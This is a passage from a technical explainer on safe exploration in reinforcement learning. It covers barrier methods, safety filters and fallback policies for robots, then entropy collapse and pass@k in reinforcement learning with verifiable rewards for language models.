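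The results for the walking robots show that the method is far from preventing accidents. Any fall counted as a violation, so the limit was effectively zero, and every algorithm exceeded it. SHAPO reduced the number of falls, but for the two-legged walker the 95th percentile of the cost per run stayed near 1, so roughly one run in 20 or more still ended in a fall. Ray and colleagues had given a general reason to expect this in 2019, arguing that standard model-free methods that keep no store of past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. They expected more from agents that remember earlier accidents or use a model to predict new ones.

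## Can an agent learn without breaking a limit at all?

An agent can avoid breaking a limit while learning only if its designer knows something about what is safe before it starts. Suppose a robot has to press one of ten identical buttons, nine of which start a fire. The algorithm must choose the first button before it has any data. Whatever probabilities it uses, it must give at least one button a probability of 0.1 or less. If that button is the safe one, the robot starts a fire with probability at least 0.9. Letting the robot press nothing would help only if the designer knew that waiting was harmless.

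An agent that knows only one safe action would have to repeat it forever, so it also needs a way to judge untried behaviour from its experience of similar behaviour. Suppose a rover must stay off slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and its designer knows that the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. If the rover measures 20 degrees where it stands, all the ground within 5 metres is safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves that an agent cannot extend its safe region without some assumption of this kind, because it could infer nothing about what lies outside the region from data collected inside it.

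The available methods apply such knowledge to whole policies, to a model of the environment or to single actions.

### Log barriers

Ni and Kamgarpour start from a policy whose expected cost the designer knows to be below the limit, and keep every later policy below it too. With J(θ) as the expected return, J_C(θ) as the expected cost and d as the limit, the algorithm maximises

J(θ) + η × log(d − J_C(θ))

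The difference d − J_C(θ) is the safety margin. As it approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the objective has a barrier at the limit. The setting η determines how far from the limit the barrier takes effect. (The log barrier in the earlier convergence results served a different purpose, which was to keep every action possible.)

The gradient of this objective is

∇J(θ) − η/(d − J_C(θ)) × ∇J_C(θ)

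The fraction acts as a penalty weight on cost, like the Lagrange multiplier, but it rises before the policy reaches the limit. In the bench example, the fast way breaks 4 glasses per run and the limit is an average of 1. With η = 0.1 and the arm fast in 10% of runs, the margin is 0.6 glasses and the penalty is 0.17 per glass. The fast way still earns more after the penalty, so the arm uses it more often. At 23.3%, the margin is 0.067 and the penalty reaches 1.5 per glass. The fast and careful ways are then equally good, so the arm stops increasing its use of the fast way. It earns 5.4 per run, compared with 5.5 for the best allowed policy.

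A large step could still jump over the barrier, so the algorithm limits how far the parameters move in one update. The longest permitted move is

a/(√(Ma) + 2b)

where a is a cautious estimate of the margin, b is a high estimate of how fast the cost changes in the direction of the step, and M bounds the curvature of the cost. Such a move uses up at most half of a. If a is 0.6 glasses, at least 0.3 remain after the update, and at least 0.15 after the next one.

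The algorithm also needs more data near the limit, because it divides by an estimated margin to set the weight it gives the limit. An error of 0.03 glasses leaves that weight between 0.16 and 0.18 when the margin is 0.6, but anywhere between about 1.0 and 2.7 when the margin is 0.067. The number of runs needed per update therefore grows as 1/η⁴, so halving η to get closer to the best policy multiplies that number by 16.

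For m limits and T updates, the probability that every policy's expected costs stay within the limits is at least 1 − mTδ, where δ is a chosen error rate. With one limit and 1,000 updates, δ = 0.00001 gives a probability of at least 99%. Raising this to 99.9% takes only about 20% more runs, because the number of runs needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Besides a safe start, the proof requires that near the limits there is always a direction that leads away from all of them at once. Without this assumption, the policy can come so close to a limit that the algorithm would need impractically precise estimates. To show that the algorithm also finds a nearly optimal policy, Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the policy class is rich enough and that policies stay random enough to explore, which is again a form of coverage.

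Reaching a return within about ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a leading algorithm that controls only the average violation. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples by 64 instead of 16. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the difference to safe exploration, but leave open whether a better algorithm or proof could reduce it. Their experiment on a small grid world confirmed that the policies were safe and that learning near the limit takes a lot of data.

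*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to an algorithm that estimates gradients by running slightly altered copies of its policy. These copies also act in the world, so the proof covers them too. With probability at least 1 − Tδ, each keeps a positive margin.

### Safe gradient flow

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want training to yield a safe policy whenever someone stops it. Their update resembles CPO's, which came close to the limits but offered only an approximate guarantee. With the same symbols as for CPO (x for the change in the parameters, g and b for the gradients of return and cost, c for the excess over the limit), the algorithm solves

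maximise g·x − |x|²/(2h) subject to qc + b·x + |x|²/(2h) ≤ 0

where h controls the step size and q is a share between 0 and 1. CPO used only the straight-line prediction c + b·x. The additional term |x|²/(2h) allows for curvature, and if h is small enough, the new excess is at most c + b·x + |x|²/(2h). By the constraint, this is at most (1 − q)c, which is still negative or zero. With q = 0.1, a policy 0.6 glasses below its limit is followed by one at least 0.54 below.

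In the earlier example with speed and height, CPO chose a step with a predicted cost change of zero, so any upward curvature in the cost would have taken the policy over its limit. Safe gradient flow with h = 0.1 raises speed by 0.060 and height by 0.103. The return rises by 0.18 and the predicted cost falls by 0.07 glasses, which leaves room for a prediction error of that size.

When gradients are estimated, updating a safe policy produces another safe policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, if the algorithm collects enough runs. With δ = 0.0001, a hundred consecutive updates are all safe with probability at least 0.98. A margin ten times smaller can require about a hundred times as many runs. The bound on the number of runs also grows slightly faster than the number of parameters, so a large neural network would need a very large number of runs to meet it.

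The method eventually comes close to a policy that, to first order, no small permitted change would improve, though a much better policy may exist elsewhere. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) extended the method to several limits and to data from other policies, which reduces the need for new runs. The extension can also bring a slightly unsafe policy back within its limits. The simulated tests were a navigation task and balancing a pole on a cart, so they provide little evidence about large networks.

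### From average cost to single runs

These guarantees concern expected cost, but a suitable cost can also limit how often runs leave a safe region. If each step outside the region costs 1 and costs are not discounted, the expected cost is at least the probability that a run leaves the region. A limit of 0.01 on the expected cost therefore keeps that probability at or below 1%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs leave the region, the designer needs to see about 300 runs without an exit.

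*A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2024) applies the log barrier to a limit of this type. A run succeeds if the agent reaches a target without leaving the safe region, and the probability of success must stay above a threshold throughout learning.

Such a limit can leave a policy free to act unsafely once a run has failed, because further unsafe steps no longer affect the success rate. In one of their examples, half the runs pass through an unsafe state by chance, and the required success rate is 0.4. The best policy aims for the target with probability 0.8 in the other half, and pursues only the reward once a run has failed. A designer who cares how much harm a failed run does needs another limit.

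### Never letting performance get worse

*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) assumes that the reward fully measures harm and uses no separate cost function. It requires each new policy to have an expected return at least as high as that of the previous policy. If the initial policy is safe by this measure, all later policies are too.

For a return whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, a step of size α along the exact gradient improves the return by at least

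α(1 − αL/2) × |∇J|²

With L = 10, improvement is certain for any step size α below 0.2, and the guaranteed amount is largest at 0.1. If the gradient is estimated from sampled data, the error must also be smaller than the gradient, or the step may make the policy worse. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a gradient ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as many runs. Learning therefore slows as the policy approaches an optimum, because the gradient shrinks there.

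Papini and colleagues therefore adjust the step size and the number of runs together, so that the return improves monotonically with high probability. Their result also covers softmax policies, whereas earlier results of this kind covered only Gaussian ones. The method needs no model of the environment or estimate of a cost limit, but its safety depends entirely on the reward. If the bench-clearing arm loses 1 point per broken glass, the fast way earns 10 − 4 = 6 points and the careful way earns 4. An arm that starts out careful can then increase its return at every update and end up breaking 4 glasses per run.

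### Falling back on a safe policy

An agent with a model of its environment can predict some dangers instead of experiencing them. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine a learned model with a cautious policy that the designer has obtained from a simulator or from logged data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, uses this prior policy as a fallback. Each round has four steps:

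1. The agent acts with its newest policy. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far in the run to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy.
2. If the total is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over.
3. The algorithm updates its model with the new data. In practice the model is a group of neural networks, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. More uncertainty raises the forecast cost.
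4. The algorithm trains the next policy inside the model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated run ends wherever the prior policy would take over, and the final reward is a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain situations.

Suppose a car has a cost limit of 10 per run and has used 4. For a wide gap between two obstacles, the pessimistic forecast is 5 more, for a total of 9, so the car may drive through. For a narrower gap, the forecast is 7 more, for a total of 11, so the car switches to the prior policy. If later data reduce the uncertainty and the forecast for the narrower gap falls to 5, the car may use that gap as well.

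Ending simulated runs at the handover turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so standard algorithms can solve it. The new policy learns to avoid handovers whenever it can safely do better without them.

Wendl and colleagues proved that the expected cost stays within the limit in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. They also proved a bound on the total return lost during learning, which implies that the average loss shrinks. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly to actions, with known bounds, and that the model's error estimates are reliable. The prior policy must be safe in every environment the designer considers possible. Its expected cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best allowed policy, a demanding condition for a policy from an imperfect simulator.

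In five simulated tasks, SOOPER learned under different physics from those in which its prior policy was trained. It kept the measured cost within the limit on all five and matched or beat the return of every competing method that also did so. It also worked with camera images in a pole-balancing task, and in a Safety Gym task with a prior policy learned from 2 million logged steps.

The most relevant test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as the prior policy, and the reported average cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is direct evidence from a physical machine, whereas most methods in this field have only simulated results. However, the cost was averaged over the repetitions, and five are too few to rule out rare failures. The car also started each run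 afresh, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks policies against several sampled models and accepts only those that are safe in all of them. If the prior policies are safe by a known margin, at least one acceptable policy always remains, so learning never stops for lack of one.

### The safe zone and the model

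The region where an agent can act safely depends on the accuracy of its model, and the model improves only with data from that region. Yang and colleagues describe learning as a search for the point where neither the region nor the model can improve further.

Their model assigns to each state and action a set of possible next states, which must include the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state respects the limit and every possible next state has at least one action in the zone. The agent can therefore stay within the limit forever by choosing actions in the zone. The zone excludes, for example, driving at full speed towards a nearby wall.

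The algorithm alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from that zone to rule out possible next states. Yang and colleagues proved that the zone never shrinks, the uncertainty never grows, and the process reaches an equilibrium. Finding the best model at each stage is NP-hard, so their practical version approximates it. On classic control tasks, this version expanded the zone within a few iterations without breaking a limit. The theory covers only environments without randomness, which is much of what makes real machines hard to predict.

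For example, the rover's first measurement, 20 degrees, lets it certify the ground within 5 metres. If it drives there and measures 24 degrees, it can certify another 3 metres. If it measures 30 degrees, it can go no further in that direction.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an agent that knows how its actions move it but not which places are safe. The agent certifies a new state only if it can also get there and back through certified states, which is a stricter version of Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement of a way back. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits during learning is then safe, a much stronger guarantee than one about average cost.

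### Shields and control barrier functions

Methods that work on single actions keep the learning algorithm and put a filter between the policy and the machine. A shield blocks any action that would break a rule. For example, a robot with a faulty motor might be forbidden to turn right twice in a row. If the action is a speed or torque, the filter usually makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule instead of blocking the action.

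Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write the correction as

minimise ½|u′ − u|² over all safe actions u′

where u is the action that the policy proposes. An action counts as safe only if some policy can keep all later steps within the limits as well.

A control barrier function is one way to define the safe actions. It gives each state a number h(s), which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. A common rule is

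h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(present state)

where κ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot hand must stay at least 10 cm from a glass, and h is the distance minus 10 cm. The hand is 50 cm away, so h = 40 cm. With κ = 0.1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, h may fall by at most 4 cm in the next step, which limits the speed towards the glass to 0.4 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.7 m/s towards the glass and 0.2 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the first speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves the second unchanged. At full permitted speed, h is 36 cm after the step and the limit falls to 0.36 m/s, so the hand slows down as it approaches.

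The filter needs accurate estimates of where the glass is and how a command moves the hand. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 5 cm, the hand can get almost as close as 5 cm to the glass while every calculation appears correct. A fast or heavy arm also needs a barrier function that accounts for its braking distance.

Designers usually respond to such uncertainty with wide safety margins. Yang and colleagues criticise most existing filters for making the permitted region unreasonably small. Learning the region from logged data can make it larger, but then the filter's safety depends on whether the log covers the dangerous situations.

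### How corrections distort the policy gradient

With a filter, the policy proposes one action and the machine carries out another. In the example, proposals of 0.5, 0.7 and 2.0 m/s towards the glass all become 0.4 m/s and have the same consequences. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

Suppose a Gaussian policy has a mean of 0.7 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the filter corrects almost every proposed speed to 0.4 m/s. A small change in the mean barely changes the hand's movement, so the true gradient is close to zero. A policy gradient that uses the proposed speed a multiplies the reward by (a − 0.7)/0.1², which averages to zero, consistent with the true gradient. If the algorithm uses the executed speed instead, the factor is (0.4 − 0.7)/0.1² = −30 at almost every step. Without a baseline, positive rewards then lower the mean and negative rewards raise it, whether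 or not a lower speed would be better.

Recording the proposed action removes this bias, because the algorithm then treats the filter as part of the environment. But the policy still gets no signal that its proposals are unsafe. Its mean can drift to 2.0 m/s without reducing the reward, and if someone removes the filter after training, the hand will move at that speed.

An alternative is to build the correction into the policy and calculate gradients through it. When the filter is active, the correction removes any change in the unsafe direction, so that part of the gradient vanishes. Markgraf and colleagues found in theory and experiments that aliasing does more damage here than when the filter is part of the environment, where the critic can smooth over some of the missing information.

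The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction, which pushes the policy back towards safe actions. If the filter caps speed at 0.4 m/s and the penalty is 1 point per m/s, a proposal of 0.5 m/s loses 0.1 points and one of 2.0 m/s loses 1.6. Markgraf and colleagues cite experiments, some of them on real quadrotors, in which proportional penalties often worked better than constant ones or none. With suitable remedies, building the filter into the policy could match or outperform treating it as part of the environment. Their theoretical analysis covers basic policy gradients but not PPO or soft actor-critic.

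*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains the policy to imitate the executed actions, giving more weight to those with higher advantages. Every example is safe, so a policy that imitated them perfectly would no longer need the filter. A network trained on finite data will imitate imperfectly, so removing the filter still involves some risk.

### Comparing the methods

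| Method | Required knowledge | Guarantee, if the assumptions hold | Exploration lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | A policy strictly below the limit; bounds on curvature | Expected cost of every policy stays within the limit, with high probability | Policies very close to the limit; large steps |
| Safe gradient flow | A safe first policy; bounds on curvature | Expected cost of the next policy stays within the limit, with high probability | Policies that small safe steps cannot reach |
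| Safe policy gradients | A safe first policy; a reward that fully measures harm | Expected return never falls, with high probability | Policies beyond a temporary loss of return |
| SOOPER | A safe fallback policy; reliable estimates of model error | Expected cost stays within the limit in every round, with high probability | Actions with a high pessimistic cost |
| Growing a safe zone | A safe starting region; a bound on how quickly conditions change | Every visited state is safe, in some cases only with high probability | Safe places that the agent cannot certify or reach |
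| Shields and barrier functions | The danger and the effect of each action near it | Every executed action is safe | Safe actions that the rule excludes |

The choice between a filter and a policy-level method depends mainly on what the designer knows. A filter gives the most direct protection if the designer knows which states are dangerous and can predict how the machine will behave. Policy-level methods require less knowledge of the environment, but they need a lot of data and individual runs can still break the limit.

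### When a safe start excludes the best policy

Some of the lost exploration is intended, because the highest return may come from behaviour that the limit should forbid. But caution can also exclude safe behaviour. Suppose the most valuable rocks lie in a valley beyond a ridge with a slope of 29 degrees. Murali and colleagues estimate safety by averaging measurements from nearby places. If the slope can change by 2 degrees per metre and the average includes places up to 1 metre away, the allowance for error stays above 2 degrees no matter how many measurements the rover takes. The algorithm therefore cannot rule out a slope above 30 degrees, so the rover never crosses the ridge. A smaller averaging distance would help, but it requires more data.

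In other cases, the agent could prove the better policy safe but never collects the necessary data. Wendl and colleagues point out that if an agent only seeks reward among policies it already considers safe, it has no reason to visit low-reward areas, even if data from there would show that a better route is safe. Earlier methods expanded the safe set first and only then pursued reward, so performance during the first phase could be arbitrarily poor. SOOPER combines the two aims by adding a bonus for uncertainty.

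Gradual updates can also prevent a safe policy from reaching a better one. Suppose a robot arm can pass safely in front of a row of glasses or behind it, and the route behind is faster. If a Gaussian policy has one mean position and little noise, small steps from the front to the back must pass through policies that hit the glasses. A method that starts in front and keeps every policy safe will therefore stay there. A richer policy could mix the two routes without using those in between, which is one reason the global guarantee for log barriers needs an assumption about the policy class.

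Permanently blocking actions can have a similar effect. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, explains that value-based methods such as Q-learning must be able to try every action in every state to find the best policy. In a four-by-four grid, a rule that allows a step to the right only after two steps up prevents the agent from ever stepping right in the bottom two rows. A rule against two consecutive steps to the right is less harmful because it blocks the action only on some visits to a state, depending on how the agent got there. Chen gives an exact condition for when such a rule preserves the best policy, but checking it requires a known environment without chance events.

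### The price of zero violation

Recent work has reduced some of the drawbacks of learning within limits. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent with several goals, such as speed and energy use, in problems with finitely many states and actions. With high probability, every policy the agent runs keeps expected costs within their limits. After T runs, the shortfall from the best safe policy is of order 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

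This result requires the designer to know a policy whose expected costs are strictly below the limits, and to know those costs exactly. If the designer knows the policy but not its costs, the algorithm can estimate them conservatively and still keep the expected costs of every policy it runs within the limits. If the designer knows neither, the algorithm first has to find a safe policy, and the total violation stays below a constant instead of being zero, which can still include a serious accident.

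Certifying states also takes less computation than it used to. Many methods use Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown function with error bounds. The computation needed to update them grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice the data takes eight times the computation. Murali and colleagues' method uses local averages, which take constant time to update. On artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, the method found nearly three times as many safe states as one based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time, and the agent never entered an unsafe state. The method requires a finite map and exact knowledge of how each action moves the rover.

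A "zero violation" guarantee can still allow a lot of harm if the limit applies to the expected amount. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that many of these guarantees rely on a safe policy whose margin below the limit is known and a bound on the harm per step, which let the agent explore aggressively with some known probability. Suppose the safe policy breaks 0.4 glasses per run on average, the limit is 1, and no policy can break more than 4. The agent could then do anything in one run out of six, because the average would be at most 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 4 = 1. If the worst run could do 4,000 glasses' worth of damage, the agent could explore this freely in only about one run in 6,700. If the damage has no bound, the agent can't explore this freely in any fixed share of runs and still be sure of staying within the limit.

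This slack disappears when the limit is zero. If the cost counts injuries, no policy can have an expected cost below zero, so none is strictly below the limit. The log barrier requires that margin, so Li and colleagues' guarantee does not apply. The designer must either accept a small positive risk or know enough about the environment to check every state or action.

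## Do language models trained by policy optimisation explore freely?

A language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Researchers who train such a model to reason usually forbid nothing, and the softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the model is allowed to produce almost any text. But most strings of tokens are gibberish, and in practice the model explores much more narrowly, trying only answers that its earlier training on text has made reasonably likely.

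### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose results a program can check, by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running tests on code. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise.

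A common algorithm for this is GRPO, the variant of PPO that also improved the door-opening robot. It works in four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same problem from the current policy, often eight.
2. Score each answer with the checking program.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Give every token in an answer that same advantage, and update the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

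If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. Since all tokens in an answer share one advantage, the update also reinforces any mistakes in an answer that still reaches the correct result.

If all eight answers get the same reward, none is better than average, and the reward produces no gradient for that problem. This often happens when a problem is very hard for the model.

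| Chance that one answer is correct | Groups of 8 with correct and wrong answers | Groups of 32 with correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 80.6% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | almost 100% |

As in the 20-step corridor, the model therefore has to produce a correct answer by chance before training can reinforce it. Pretraining provides the coverage that well-chosen starting states provide in convergence proofs. Where pretraining has left a gap, GRPO has few correct answers to reinforce.

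Some methods deliberately widen the search. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes a larger sample when the whole first group fails, using a higher "temperature", a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts about a fifth of the training answers with steps written by a smaller, weaker model. The model being trained then has to continue from text it would rarely have produced itself, though the opening steps may lead in the wrong direction.

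### Why entropy collapses

GRPO also tends to reduce the randomness it relies on to explore. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's average entropy per token fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero during training, mostly within the first 50 steps. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

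Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, observed the same pattern in eleven models from four families. According to Leon Ericsson's blog summary of the paper (2025), the models lost 73% of their entropy in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and made 76% of their eventual gains in the same period. The results fitted the formula

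R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is the score on test problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants estimated for each model. If the formula holds, the score cannot rise above b − a, which it reaches when the entropy is zero.

The explanation is a covariance. Wang and colleagues state the result for a softmax policy and a natural gradient step of size η. In a single state, it is

change in H ≈ −η × Cov( log π(a|s), A(s, a) )

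The covariance is positive when the more likely actions have the higher advantages. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the likely token leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and the unlikely one 40%, their advantages are +0.02 and −0.18. The covariance is then 0.040, and with η = 1 the entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.287. If the unlikely token instead leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, the covariance is −0.040 and the entropy rises to 0.366.

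A pretrained model's likely tokens are usually the better ones, so most updates lower the entropy. That is desirable when the model has found the right answer, but entropy also falls when the likely token is only somewhat better than the alternatives tried so far, which is premature convergence again.

The formula has a mixed record of predicting real training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the covariance and the change in entropy throughout several runs and found that they were only weakly correlated. It suggests that this is likely because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in practice. I would trust the formula to explain why entropy usually falls, but not to predict by how much.

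### A higher clipping limit and token-level control

The simplest remedy is to let the probabilities of rare tokens rise faster. Clip-Higher, part of the DAPO algorithm, raises the upper limit of PPO's clip from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower limit at 20%. With the higher limit, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 updates instead of 22.

There is a theoretical case for raising the upper clip limit, as Clip-Higher does. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, the upper clip lowers entropy even when the rewards are random. Some of the entropy collapse may therefore come from the clip, regardless of which answers are correct. But Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, object that raising the limit for all tokens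 also lets likely tokens keep gaining probability. They raise it for unlikely tokens and lower it for likely ones. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that Clip-Higher prevented the collapse but not a later stall in performance.

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original fraction for Clip-Cov as 2 tokens in 10,000. On verl's *Recipe* page, Cui and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter model.

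Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower the entropy, then rescales the updates so that the total increase equals the total decrease. If the increases add up to 1 and the decreases to 3, it multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1.5 and those that lower it by 0.5. Xu and colleagues compared OPEFO with the other remedies on six sets of mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of 30 problems from a 2024 US school competition, AIME24, that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

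| Method | Average accuracy on six sets | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Clip-Higher | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 62.4% |

All the remedies improved average accuracy over ordinary GRPO, but only KL-Cov and OPEFO solved more of the competition problems within 32 attempts, and by less than one problem out of 30. The entropy bonus did worst on that measure. It made the entropy grow uncontrollably after about 400 steps, and the answers became much longer. GRPO with one update per batch matched or beat several remedies even though its entropy collapsed too. Xu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each run by its score on the same problem sets, which makes small differences less trustworthy.

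More entropy is not always better. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early on and still reached 71.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems. A Clip-Cov run in the same experiments fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers had begun to hit the length limit, almost every attempt failed, and groups of attempts with no successes gave the algorithm no signal to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from practice, also concludes that Clip-Cov slows collapse but does not always prevent it, and that low entropy is sometimes productive.

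### An experiment with a target for entropy

In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can keep improving a model for thousands of steps if its entropy stays near a target. Their formula for a single token's effect on entropy shows why a small correction may be enough. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, reinforcing the unlikely token once raises entropy nine times as much as reinforcing the likely one lowers it. But the likely token comes up nine times as often, so the two effects cancel if success doesn't depend on the choice. A slight advantage for the likely token then pushes entropy towards collapse, which a little extra weight on the unlikely token can offset.

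In answers with a positive advantage, STARE takes the 10% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and multiplies their advantages by 1.1. It does this only while the average entropy is below 0.3, and otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged.

In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, for 5,000 steps. Each step used 64 problems from a collection of 100,000, with eight answers per problem. The comparison algorithm was an improved GRPO that replaces groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Neither algorithm had a KL penalty.

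With the improved GRPO, entropy approached zero by step 1,000, and accuracy on the competition problems stopped rising at about the same time. With STARE, entropy stayed near 0.3 and accuracy was still rising at the end of training.

| Test | Improved GRPO | STARE |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 37.1% | 44.2% |
| AIME25, the 2025 competition | 17.7% | 23.8% |
| Average of six sets | 49.1% | 54.4% |

The share of problems solved within 32 attempts was also higher throughout training, so the method did not gain accuracy by reducing variety. It also helped models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

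Luo and colleagues then varied the weight, with and without the entropy target. Without the target, even a weight of 1.01 slowed the collapse, weights of 1.05 or more made entropy grow steadily, and weights of 2 or more made it diverge. With the target, any weight from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near 0.3. Xu and colleagues' results also indicate that the imbalance is small, because their method's average correction was only about 0.1%.

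This is good evidence that preventing collapse can extend useful training. The gain on AIME24 is about two problems out of 30, averaged over 32 attempts at each, but the improvement on other sets makes luck a less likely explanation. The comparison with the improved GRPO is the fairest, since Luo and colleagues took many of the other competitors' scores from earlier publications. They also tested their own method themselves. The results do not show whether STARE solves problems that the original model could not.

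### New solutions or more frequent old ones?

Researchers usually study that question with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k for one problem, they sample N answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of N. With two correct answers out of 128, pass@8 is 12%.

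Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves each of six problems in 70% of attempts and each of the other four in 0.01%. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 42%, while pass@128 falls from 99.9% to about 60%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one of their training runs, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more at k = 128 before this training than after it. They conclude that current RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't give it fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

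A model might guess the right number after faulty reasoning, so the researchers read both models' answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. Sampling 32 answers per problem in training instead of eight raised the trained model's pass@k slightly, but the original model still overtook it. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original's did not close the gap either, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results.

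Other evidence is weaker. Yue and colleagues argue that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the original model, but they compared probabilities for answers to only two problems. A finite number of samples also cannot show that a solution was absent. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 97% of the time. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce every solution. A solution can therefore be "new" only in the sense that it was out of practical reach before.

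On that reading, amplification can produce new solutions. Suppose a proof needs two ideas, and the model produces each with probability 0.01, so it finds the proof once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 0.5, the model finds the proof in a quarter of its attempts, although neither idea was new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training tasks in a curriculum can take a model beyond its original capacity.

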